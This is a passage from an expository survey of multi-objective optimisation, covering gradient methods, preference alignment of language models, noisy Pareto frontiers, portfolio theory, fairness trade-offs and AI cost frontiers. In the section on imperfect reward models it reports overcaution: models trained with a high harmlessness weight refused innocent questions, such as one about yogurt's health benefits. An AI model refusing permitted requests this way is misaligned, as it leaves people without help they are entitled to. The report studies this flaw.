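Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, made MGDA practical for large networks. For more than two tasks, they find the shortest vector with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly applies the two-task formula and needs only the inner products between gradients.

Computing a separate gradient for each task multiplies the training time by roughly the number of tasks. Many networks first convert the input into an internal representation that all the tasks share. Sener and Koltun take gradients with respect to this representation instead of the parameters, which requires only one backward pass through the shared part of the network. They minimise the length of the combined representation gradient because, by the chain rule, the length of the combined parameter gradient is at most a fixed multiple of it.

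In "Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization" (2018), Sener and Koltun tested their method on problems with 2 to 40 tasks, including reading overlapping handwritten digits, labelling photographs of faces and interpreting street scenes. They reported better results than existing multi-task methods and networks trained separately for each task.

Sener and Koltun also argued that minimising a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete. This is too strong, because any minimiser of a positively weighted sum is efficient, however much the tasks compete. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) objects, more accurately, that weighted sums cannot handle concave parts of a frontier. It adds that choosing good weights can be very difficult even for an experienced practitioner.

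### The replications of 2022

Two groups then compared the new methods with carefully trained weighted sums. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) simply added up the losses and used standard techniques to regularise and stabilise training. This matched or outperformed the specialised methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large-scale experiments on language and vision tasks. They found that the specialised methods did no better than traditional optimisation could, despite the extra computation.

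Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found gains because many specialised methods partly act as regularisers, which limit how closely a network fits its training data. A baseline without regularisation would then look worse for reasons unrelated to conflicts between tasks. To explain the same gains, Xin and colleagues point to common training pitfalls that can produce poor results.

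Step size can cause a similar confusion. In the example with two gradients, the shortest vector has length 2.2 and the equally weighted average has length 4.0. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, MGDA therefore takes a step about half as long as equal weighting does. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

### What weighted sums cannot reach

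The replications did not show that varying the objectives' weights can produce every efficient network. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) examined this question in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* for linear networks with k regression tasks. Such a network compresses each input to q numbers, and a separate output layer for each task makes a prediction from them.

If q is at least k, the network can match the best linear prediction for every task at once. The frontier is then a single point, and training with any positive task weights reaches it. Hu and colleagues note that the same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough. If q is less than k, the network's capacity is limited, so improving its predictions for one task can worsen those for another.

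With q = 1, training the network amounts to choosing a unit vector s. Minimising the loss on task i then means maximising the score (ŷi·s)², where ŷi is the vector of best linear predictions for task i on the training data.

For example, suppose there are three tasks, each ŷi has length 1, and each pair has an inner product of −0.2. The network can achieve the scores (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), and this balanced result is efficient. It can also achieve (0.6, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.6). The average of these three vectors is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so for any weights, at least one of them has a weighted score of 0.4 or more. Therefore, no weights select the balanced result.

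Hu and colleagues show that for q = 1 the attainable set consists of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, one for each pattern of signs of the products ŷi·s, counting a pattern and its reverse as one. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses can miss efficient points where these surfaces meet. The whole frontier lies on one surface exactly when reversing the signs of some of the vectors ŷi can make all their inner products non-negative. This is always possible for two tasks, but not for the three tasks in the example, because reversing one vector changes the signs of two inner products and leaves the third negative.

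They also suggest choosing between networks at random as a remedy, which would raise the average score on every task to 0.4 in the example. In their experiments on a real dataset, specialised methods found balanced solutions that weighted sums did not.

These results are compatible with the replications. A weighted sum can miss efficient networks when capacity is scarce, but this did not give the specialised methods an advantage on the benchmarks that Kurin, Xin and their colleagues used. One possible reason is that the networks had spare capacity. Another is that a method that can stop at an unsupported point may still fail to find a good one.

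### Conflicting gradients in language models

By 2025, researchers were applying these methods to *alignment*, the training that makes a language model's responses fit human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher under the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a reward model.

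Helpfulness and harmlessness are the most common pair of objectives. They conflict, for example, when someone asks how to build a bomb. The experiments below all use models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, and higher scores are better.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that corrects each training step. RACO first averages the objectives' gradients using the user's weights, which gives g0. It then adds a correction of length c‖g0‖ in the direction of another average of the gradients, chosen to help the objective that would otherwise fare worst. The correction comes from conflict-averse gradient descent, a 2021 method.

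With the earlier gradients (9, −2) and (−1, 3) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, g0 is (7, −1). Its inner product with the second gradient is −10, so a step against g0 raises the second loss. With c = 0.4, the corrected vector is about (6.1, 1.7), and the inner product is −1.1. A step against this vector still lowers the first loss but raises the second much less.

Chen and colleagues found that the correction could put too much weight on the objective the user cares about less. They therefore cap each weight in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. If the correction's weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the user's are 0.8 and 0.2, the capped weights are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

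RACO was first used to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. These conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 training examples, where the better summary was also the longer one. RACO was compared with AMoPO, which also needs no reward model, and with DPO on a weighted sum of the losses. It had the best frontier on both models. With unequal weights, AMoPO and DPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

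The results on safety were less uniform. GPT-5.1, instructed to prioritise harmlessness, compared responses from RACO and the two baselines. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons, depending on the setting. But with equal weights on Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it won only 48.8% against one baseline and 47.0% against the other. Apart from rounding, the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests small samples and a margin of error of several points. Chen and colleagues explain that at high harmlessness weights, RACO gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. A judge instructed to put harmlessness first may choose the opposite compromise, even if both are efficient.

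Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which RACO converges is a stationary point of the weighted loss, the same kind of point that ordinary training on a weighted sum converges to. Any advantage must therefore come from which stationary point RACO reaches or how quickly it gets there, so a fair test again depends on how well the baseline is tuned. Chen and colleagues tuned c for each model family, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8.

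### Accepting temporary losses

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, propose nearly the opposite remedy. They argue that methods that avoid harming any objective can get stuck at poor compromises, and that a temporary loss on one objective may lead to a better result. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for such a loss when the other objectives gain.

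Reinforcement learning assigns each choice of word an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse it is than expected. PLC computes one advantage per objective. When an objective's advantage is negative and the weighted total S of the others is positive, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by 2/(1 + exp(S/τ)), where τ controls how sharply this factor falls as S grows. Suppose two equally weighted objectives have advantages of 1 and −1. An ordinary weighted sum gives 0, so the choice has no effect on training. With τ = 1, PLC gives about 0.23, which makes the choice more likely. With τ = 0.05, one of the two best settings in the experiments, PLC almost eliminates the negative advantage and gives 0.5.

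Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 160,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With equal weights, PLC received an average score of 7.49 from DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, a method based on MGDA. Without its special treatment of losses, PLC is similar to a weighted sum, and this version received lower rewards.

The theory behind PLC is less convincing. Tan and colleagues identify a bad compromise by how much the other objectives could gain if one objective were allowed to get worse. But a large potential gain does not show that a better compromise exists. Wherever the weighted gradients cancel, the potential gain equals the weight of the objective allowed to get worse times the length of its gradient. In the running example with equal weights, this is 1 at x = 1, which is already an efficient option.

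RACO and PLC each outperformed their baselines. However, the two studies used different baselines and did not compare the methods with each other, so they do not show whether it works better to protect the losing objective or to neglect it temporarily.

### One model for many trade-offs

A developer who wants to offer users a choice of compromises could train a separate model for each set of weights, but this takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* take less, because the developer trains only one model per objective and then blends the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter of the blend is 0.7 times its value in the first model plus 0.3 times its value in the second.

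Blending requires models with the same architecture and starting point, and the training does not ensure that the blends are efficient. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the losses are 4(x − 1)² + y² and x² + 4(y − 1)². Training on each loss separately gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an equal blend of the two is (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 1.25 on each objective. Training directly on the equally weighted sum gives (0.8, 0.8), with a loss of 0.8 on each.

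A third approach is to train a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls this method MAESTRO. It places an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. During training, the method draws different weights for different questions and rewards each response according to the weights in the instruction. The model can then learn to change its behaviour when the percentages change.

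The choice of training weights affects which users benefit from training. If a change to the model raises its reward by 1 for 90% of the weights and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%, the average reward rises by 0.8, even though the users whom the model serves worst may lose out. MAESTRO therefore repeatedly shifts the distribution of training weights towards those with the lowest rewards. A limitation of this rule is that a low reward may be due to strong conflict between the objectives at those weights rather than room for the model to improve.

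Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with other methods by training Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of potentially harmful questions. Bone soups, a version of rewarded soups, train the original models on mixtures of objectives. Rewards-in-Context puts target rewards in the prompt, and Panacea builds the objectives' weights into the model's adjustable parameters. The table gives the computation for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the hypervolume for two pairs of objectives.

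| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each of 11 weightings | 101.94 | not reported | not reported |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Bone soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 |

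On a summarisation task, MAESTRO and bone soups performed almost equally well, with hypervolumes of 1.478 and 1.470 respectively. Lee and colleagues omitted one step of the bone soups method because the published code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

In the paper's plots, MAESTRO matched or exceeded even the separately trained models. If each of those models had earned the highest possible weighted reward for its weights, no other model could have exceeded it. The separate training runs must therefore have fallen short of the highest attainable rewards, either because training was incomplete or because of the penalty for drifting from the original model. MAESTRO could also have fallen short, so its results are an attained frontier and do not show where the true one lies.

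### EvoPref and the reach of gradient training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *EvoPref* that gradient training converges to a narrow range of behaviour and misses much of the variety that evolution can find. They used NSGA-II to evolve a population of 32 *adapters*, small sets of changes to the parameters of Mistral-7B, for 50 generations. The objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An archive divided the space of scores into 1,000 cells and kept the best adapter found in each. At the end of a run, it held 187 adapters on average.

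The EvoPref study ran each method 30 times, with a budget of 48 GPU hours per run. To measure variety, it divided prompts into 50 groups and counted the groups on which a method was more than 60% accurate. The median was 82.5% for EvoPref, 70.0% for ORPO, the best gradient method tested, and 67.1% for DPO. About 23% of the adapters in the final archives had combinations of scores that no gradient run had reached.

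This seems to conflict with MAESTRO, which covers a wide range of trade-offs with one gradient-trained model. The difference comes mainly from the baselines. Each gradient method in the EvoPref study produced a single model per run, with no weights to vary, so it represented only one compromise, while EvoPref produced an archive. Guo and colleagues did not test a model that takes weights as input, a blend of models or a series of gradient runs with different weights.

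Other results also weaken the claim about gradients. Random search reached 68.8% on the same measure of variety, more than DPO. EvoPref without crowding distance reached only 70.0%, the same as ORPO, so evolution alone does not explain EvoPref's lead. On RewardBench, a test of how well models predict human preferences, the gap between EvoPref and ORPO was half a percentage point.

MAESTRO maximises weighted sums, so its guarantees cover only supported points, and it does not prove that gradient training can reach the whole frontier either. EvoPref and MAESTRO also used different models, objectives and measures. Together, their results suggest that one run of ordinary preference training covers few trade-offs, but that gradient training over many weightings of the objectives can cover far more. A direct test would give both methods the same model, scorers and computing budget.

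### Training prompts and the apparent ceiling

The frontier also depends on the training data. Huang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) that the apparent limit on combining safety with helpfulness comes from prompts that test only one of them. If every safety prompt is a plainly harmful request, a model can learn to refuse without learning to be helpful and safe in the same response.

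To test this, they sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of the responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and taking more samples did not help. They then trained a Llama-3 model on the best and worst responses, using safety and helpfulness data together. In head-to-head comparisons of helpfulness, the model won 54.4%, 53.0% and 54.3% of the time with 16, 32 and 64 samples. It was harmless more than 99% of the time in each case.

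Their method, MORA, creates prompts that require both qualities.

1. Find prompts on which the model scores poorly on one objective, such as helpfulness.
2. Use a language model to combine each with a prompt that has a complementary purpose.
3. Sample several responses to each new prompt, and keep the prompts that produce both safe and unsafe ones.
4. Choose the version with the largest difference in helpfulness between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one. Use these two as the preferred and rejected responses for DPO.

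In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3 for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence, replacing the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. When the helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback, MORA did better on all three objectives than OrthAlign, the strongest baseline.

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthAlign | 87.30% | 71.57% | 66.58% |
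| MORA | 99.71% | 76.64% | 72.53% |

With helpfulness data from another dataset, HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO had a slightly higher helpfulness win rate than MORA (72.91% against 72.54%). But it was harmless only 51.92% of the time, compared with 99.86% for MORA.

These gains show that the earlier models were not on the frontier of what their architecture allows, but they do not rule out a conflict between safety and helpfulness. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on separate, general questions. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of request can score well on both measures, even if a particular harmful request still forces a choice between answering and refusing. MAESTRO's scores differ in that both reward models score the same responses.

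It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from combining purposes in one prompt. When Huang and colleagues gradually added up to 5,000 of their examples to a fixed safety dataset, helpfulness rose, but so did the amount of training data. Adding the same number of ordinary prompts would help separate the two effects.

### Imperfect reward models

A frontier also depends on the scorer. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on HH-RLHF with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. Training had therefore moved the models along a frontier that partly reflected an error in the first reward model.

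Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with new reward models to see how far such errors affected their comparison. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the reinforcement learning methods. It had learned to reproduce scores from particular reward models, and this did not carry over to others.

Changing the scorer can change whether one model dominates another. In the study by Tan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated PLC above one of the models trained for a single objective on both helpfulness (5.71 against 3.57) and harmlessness (9.28 against 8.71), so PLC dominated that model. The reward models also gave PLC the higher score for helpfulness but gave it a much lower score for harmlessness (0.18 against 1.12), so by their scores neither model dominated the other.

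EvoPref has a related weakness, because Guo and colleagues used the same model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to select adapters for harmlessness and to test their safety. An adapter that benefits from that model's mistakes would do well at both stages.

The choice of scorers can also determine whether there is much of a trade-off. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. On BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed only 26% of the time, so improving one score usually lowered the other. For summaries, the models for overall quality and faithfulness to the original post agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality model with another that agreed with the faithfulness model about as often as the first had, MAESTRO's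 frontier shrank to a single point, and its responses were almost the same whatever weights the prompt specified.

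## Frontiers estimated from data and studies of people choosing from them

Changing the scorer can change an estimated frontier, as the experiments with language models showed. Random error can also change it, even when the scorer measures the right thing.

Suppose a researcher tests twenty systems that each have a true score of 70, where higher is better, and each result has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top result will be about 73.7 on average, because the largest of twenty such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations. Each measurement is unbiased, but selecting the highest one introduces a bias because a system with a positive error is more likely to be selected. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this effect, which Smith and Winkler named the "optimizer's curse" in 2006, to overfitting in machine learning.

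With two criteria, noise can also create an apparent trade-off where none exists. If the twenty systems are equally good on both criteria, their true frontier is a single point. But if the errors on the two criteria are independent, an average of 3.6 systems will look undominated, and users will seem to have to give up one quality to get the other. If the systems are sorted by their results on the first criterion, best first, the k-th system is undominated only if it beats every earlier system on the second, which has probability 1/k. The average is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. With three criteria it is 7.3.

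*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of methods for tuning the settings of learning algorithms, warns that most options on a noisy frontier may be there only because of lucky results. An efficient option can also be left off the frontier because of an unlucky result.

Noise can also misdirect the search. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) added errors of 5% of each objective's range to a test problem. The usual rule picks the candidate with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. It made no allowance for results that were good by luck, so noise misdirected its evaluations and the frontier it found was clumped. The paper's own rule allows for uncertainty about the options already tested.

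### Correcting for luck

The simplest remedy is to repeat each measurement. Averaging four results per system halves the error, so the winner's average excess falls from 3.7 points to 1.9. Reducing it to 0.37 takes 100 results per system. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) therefore varies the number of repeats using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from existing results.

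Another remedy is to choose options using one set of data and report their scores on another. The errors in the second set did not affect the choice, so they do not tend to make the chosen options look better than they are. However, the bias returns if the researcher uses the new scores to pick the frontier again.

Cattelani and Fortino (2023), in *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms*, look for small sets of genes that predict a cancer's subtype or a patient's survival. Their objectives are predictive accuracy and the number of genes. Such studies have many genes and few patients, so some gene sets fit the data by chance. To account for this, they use held-out data to correct the search itself in three steps.

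1. Run the search on some of the patients, and measure how far each selected gene set falls short of its estimated accuracy on the others.
2. Fit a model that predicts this shortfall from the estimated accuracy, its standard deviation and the number of genes.
3. Search again using all the patients, subtracting the predicted shortfall from each score.

The correction can change which gene sets reach the frontier because the predicted shortfall varies between them. Subtracting the same constant from every set would leave the ranking unchanged. On three kidney and breast cancer datasets, the correction improved the results on patients whose data were not used in the search.

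Researchers can also keep every option that might be efficient, given the uncertainty. Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, put a box around each measured vector to show where the true vector plausibly lies. They drop an option only if the worst corner of another option's box dominates the best corner of its own.

Suppose three options have measured vectors X = (10, 10), Y = (13, 14) and Z = (11, 12), smaller values are better, and every value could be off by 1. The worst corner of X's box is (11, 11), which dominates the best corner of Y's box, (12, 13), so the rule drops Y. The best corner of Z's box is (10, 11), which (11, 11) does not dominate, so Z stays even though X's measured vector dominates Z's. If all the boxes contain the true vectors, the rule never drops an efficient option. If the probability that they all do is 95%, the remaining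 list includes every efficient option with probability at least 95%.

This guarantee makes the list longer. Zhao and Eckman simulated 1,001 ways to divide 20 waiting spaces among ten servers. In one test, the best design was the one with the least idle time among those with an average wait of at most 7.5 time units. Three versions of the method kept between 51 and 58 designs on average and included the best one in all 1,000 repetitions. A bootstrap heuristic kept 12 on average but included the best design in only 95 repetitions.

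A confidence interval for a winner's true score must also account for the selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that intervals designed to be valid for the particular option selected can become infinitely long when several options are nearly tied. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, avoid this by adding a little randomness to the selection. This tells them exactly how likely each selection was, so they can correct for it. In one simulation, an older method's intervals were almost six times as long as the new method's. The new method applies to rankings by a single score, such as leaderboards, rather than to frontiers.

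### Portfolios of risk and return

In 1952, Harry Markowitz modelled investing as a trade-off between expected return and risk. If an investor puts a share wi of her money into asset i, her expected return is the sum of wiμi, where μi is the asset's expected return. The variance of her return is the sum of wiwjσij over all pairs of assets, where σij measures how much their returns move together. Minimising the variance for each required return traces out the frontier. Holding several assets reduces risk because their ups and downs partly cancel. For example, an equal mix of two uncorrelated assets, each with a standard deviation of 20%, has a standard deviation of about 14%. Investors have long known that portfolios chosen from an estimated frontier can perform worse than expected.

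The model requires the true averages and covariances of asset returns, but investors have only estimates from past returns. An optimiser therefore favours assets whose past returns were high by chance.

Suppose ten uncorrelated funds each earn 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Equal weighting is then the best choice and earns 0.63 points of extra return per point of risk, a measure called the Sharpe ratio. With ten years of data, an analyst's estimate of each fund's average has a standard error of 6.3 points. If she knows the risks exactly and maximises the estimated Sharpe ratio, her portfolio will appear to have a ratio of about 1.2. Its true ratio will be about 0.34, little more than half that of equal weighting.

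DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weighting with 14 portfolio models on seven datasets of real returns. The models included Markowitz's and extensions designed to reduce estimation error. They used past returns to choose each model's portfolio, then measured how it performed afterwards. No model consistently beat equal weighting on the Sharpe ratio, on a measure of return adjusted for the investor's dislike of risk, or on the amount of trading required. They calculated that, for US shares, the optimised portfolios would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

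In 2012, Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek replied that the result was largely due to the test's design, which focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They proposed rules that trade less and reported that these beat equal weighting even with high trading costs. But a rule can win by luck when researchers compare rules on only a few datasets. Bowei Li raises this concern about 13 rules said to beat equal weighting, and proposes judging them across many datasets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

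These results are consistent with Markowitz's mathematics, which gives the correct frontier for the numbers the investor supplies. But a portfolio chosen from that frontier can lie well inside the true frontier.

### Fairness and accuracy in public programmes

Estimation can also change how large a trade-off appears. Around 2020, much machine learning research assumed that making a model fairer would noticeably reduce its accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020; journal version 2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested this assumption on programmes that could help only a limited number of people.

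They measured accuracy by *precision*, the share of selected people who were in need. They measured fairness by comparing *recall*, the share of people in need whom the programme selected, between groups. If a programme selects 30% of the white people in need and 20% of the Black people in need, recall is 50% higher for white people.

Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall across groups by using a different score threshold for each group while keeping the total number selected fixed. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later period.

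| Programme | Who or what the model selects | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | race and ethnicity | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | properties likely to have serious violations | neighbourhood income | 0.47 |
| Support for students, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | students over the usual age for their grade and others | 0.71 |
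| School crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded | school poverty | 0.83 |

Before the adjustment, disparities in recall ranged from 50% to 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced them. The p-values alone would not rule out a loss of precision, since a small study can miss a real difference, but precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases.

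Part of the explanation is that the first steps away from the most accurate selection reduce accuracy very little. Suppose a programme selects 500 people, and the last person selected from each of two groups has a 50% chance of being in need. Replacing one of them with the next person from the other group then barely changes the expected number of correct selections. If 50 swaps in the same direction lower the last person's chance of being in need to 45% in one group and raise it to 55% in the other, the average swap loses 0.05 of a correct selection, so precision falls by 2.5 in 500, or half a percentage point. The same happens near x = 0 in the running example.

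Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the trade-off could be larger if a programme had room for more people, or if the data predicted need much less well for one group. They also tried choosing the best model for each group separately, but this was less effective at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population. A likely reason is the winner's curse, since the best of many models on a small group tends to look better than it is. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, this approach became competitive.

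Later theory helps explain when fairness requires a large sacrifice in other objectives. In 2022, the economists Annie Liang, Jay Lu and Xiaosheng Mu showed that the shape of the frontier depends on whether the available data favour one group. Suppose an algorithm designed purely to help group B still makes fewer errors for group A. Any further step towards equal error rates must then raise A's error rate without lowering B's. In the same year, Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that policies required to satisfy certain causal definitions of fairness are almost always Pareto dominated, meaning that everyone with preferences from a broad class would favour another policy. Neither result contradicts the four case studies, which used a different definition of fairness and show only that the sacrifice can be negligible.

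### Cost and performance of AI systems

The frontier between the cost and performance of AI systems is also uncertain because it moves within months. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark, and on the other eight a cheaper run performed at least as well.

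Kapoor and colleagues draw each frontier as a convex curve, because a user can assign tasks at random to two agents and get an average cost and accuracy between theirs. The software that supplies a model's prompts and tools also affects cost and accuracy. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and software differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

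Which models are on the frontier also depends on how cost is measured. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens (pieces of text) processed, but for only one when it was measured in dollars. Price changes, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of its o3 model, affect dollar costs but not token counts.

Two points on a measured frontier can differ by less than the sampling error. In the more recent *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of 75 healthcare tasks for $136, and Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354. Both are on the measured frontier. The gap of five tasks is 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 points if the two sets of results are independent. If the test were repeated, Sonnet could easily match or beat Opus, and Opus would then drop off the frontier.

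Repeated trials can also measure reliability as a separate objective. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 independent attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. For success on a single attempt, the frontier was GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. When a task counted only if all 20 attempts succeeded, GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra ranked eighth by cost per successful attempt.

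*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked how fast the frontier moves by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By April, a frontier drawn in January therefore overstates the price of a given score by almost a factor of two. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) dates the measured trend from 2023.

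Other measures give very different rates. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* examines a single score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers to build price indices like those statistical agencies publish.

| What the study prices | Change |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold fall per year |
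| About 27% on FrontierMath, April to December 2025 (Epoch AI) | threefold fall in eight months |
| Tokens from models of equal quality (Zhu) | roughly halves each year |
| Tokens from the same model (Zhu) | falls about 10% per year |
| A completed task (Zhu) | no longer falling |

Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option at each score, while Zhu's indices describe the wider market. Zhu also found that reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate text, increased tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running the most capable models became more expensive even as token prices dropped. Buyers can therefore save a great deal if they are content with last year's performance, but may save nothing if they always move to the newest model.

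The quality measure also adds uncertainty. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total of 0.73. So a benchmark can rank models reliably but still measure the gaps between them poorly.

### Three ways to involve a chooser

Even when the frontier is known perfectly, someone has to choose a point on it. They can state their preferences before, during or after the search.

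*Stating preferences first* takes only one optimisation. For example, if the traveller values an hour at 30 euros, a weighted sum returns flight B. However, she has to state her preferences before she knows which flights are available. If she sets a limit of 150 euros, she gets flight A and never learns that a flight three hours shorter was available for 30 euros above her limit.

*Choosing from a computed frontier* avoids this problem, because she sees A, B and D before she decides. But computing a whole frontier can take a lot of computation, and people find it hard to compare many options on more than a few objectives. Rules for finding a knee point make the choice easier, but the point they find can depend on how the analyst scales the objectives.

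In *interactive search*, the computer shows an option, the chooser says what she would like to improve, and the computer shows another. She learns what is possible without seeing every option, but her final choice may depend on which option she saw first.

### Experiments with human choosers

In *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) tested whether people anchor on the starting point, meaning that they stay close to the first value they see. Their participants solved a problem with three objectives using two interactive methods.

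In the Zionts–Wallenius method, the computer proposes an efficient option and asks whether the user would accept particular trade-offs. Each answer rules out some weights. For example, a user who accepts a loss of one unit on f1 for a gain of three on f2 must give f1 less than three times the weight of f2. The computer then picks new weights consistent with all the answers and repeats the process until the user rejects every trade-off. In a free search, by contrast, users explore the options in whatever order they like.

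The starting point influenced the final choice in the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no statistically significant effect in the free search. Buchanan and Corner suggest that a method's structure affects anchoring. A plausible explanation is that in the Zionts–Wallenius method, an early answer influenced by the starting point permanently rules out some weights, whereas people searching freely can go back. The free-search result is weaker evidence, because a non-significant result does not show that the starting point had no effect.

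Kaisa Miettinen and colleagues later designed NAUTILUS, a family of methods that start from a deliberately bad point and improve every objective at each step. Users never accept a loss, so they have less reason to stay near the start. In an experiment published in 2024, Bekir Afsar, Miettinen and colleagues compared a NAUTILUS method with two others. In the reference point method, users state the value they want for each objective. In NIMBUS, they say which objectives should improve and which may get worse. Each participant used one method and then answered questions about mental effort, how well the method captured their preferences, and their confidence in the result. The findings suggested that methods that don't require losses are better for exploring the whole frontier, and that methods like NIMBUS are better for the final adjustments.

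Questionnaires cannot establish whether people found the option that was best for them, because nobody knows their true preferences. *ParetoChat* (2026), which tests a chat interface for interactive search, replaces people with a simulated chooser whose preferences follow a hidden formula. The researchers can then calculate how far each method's final option falls short of the best one. They use the number of options the chooser inspects as a stand-in for mental effort. But a simulated chooser may not get tired or change its mind as people do, so this kind of test can only complement human experiments.

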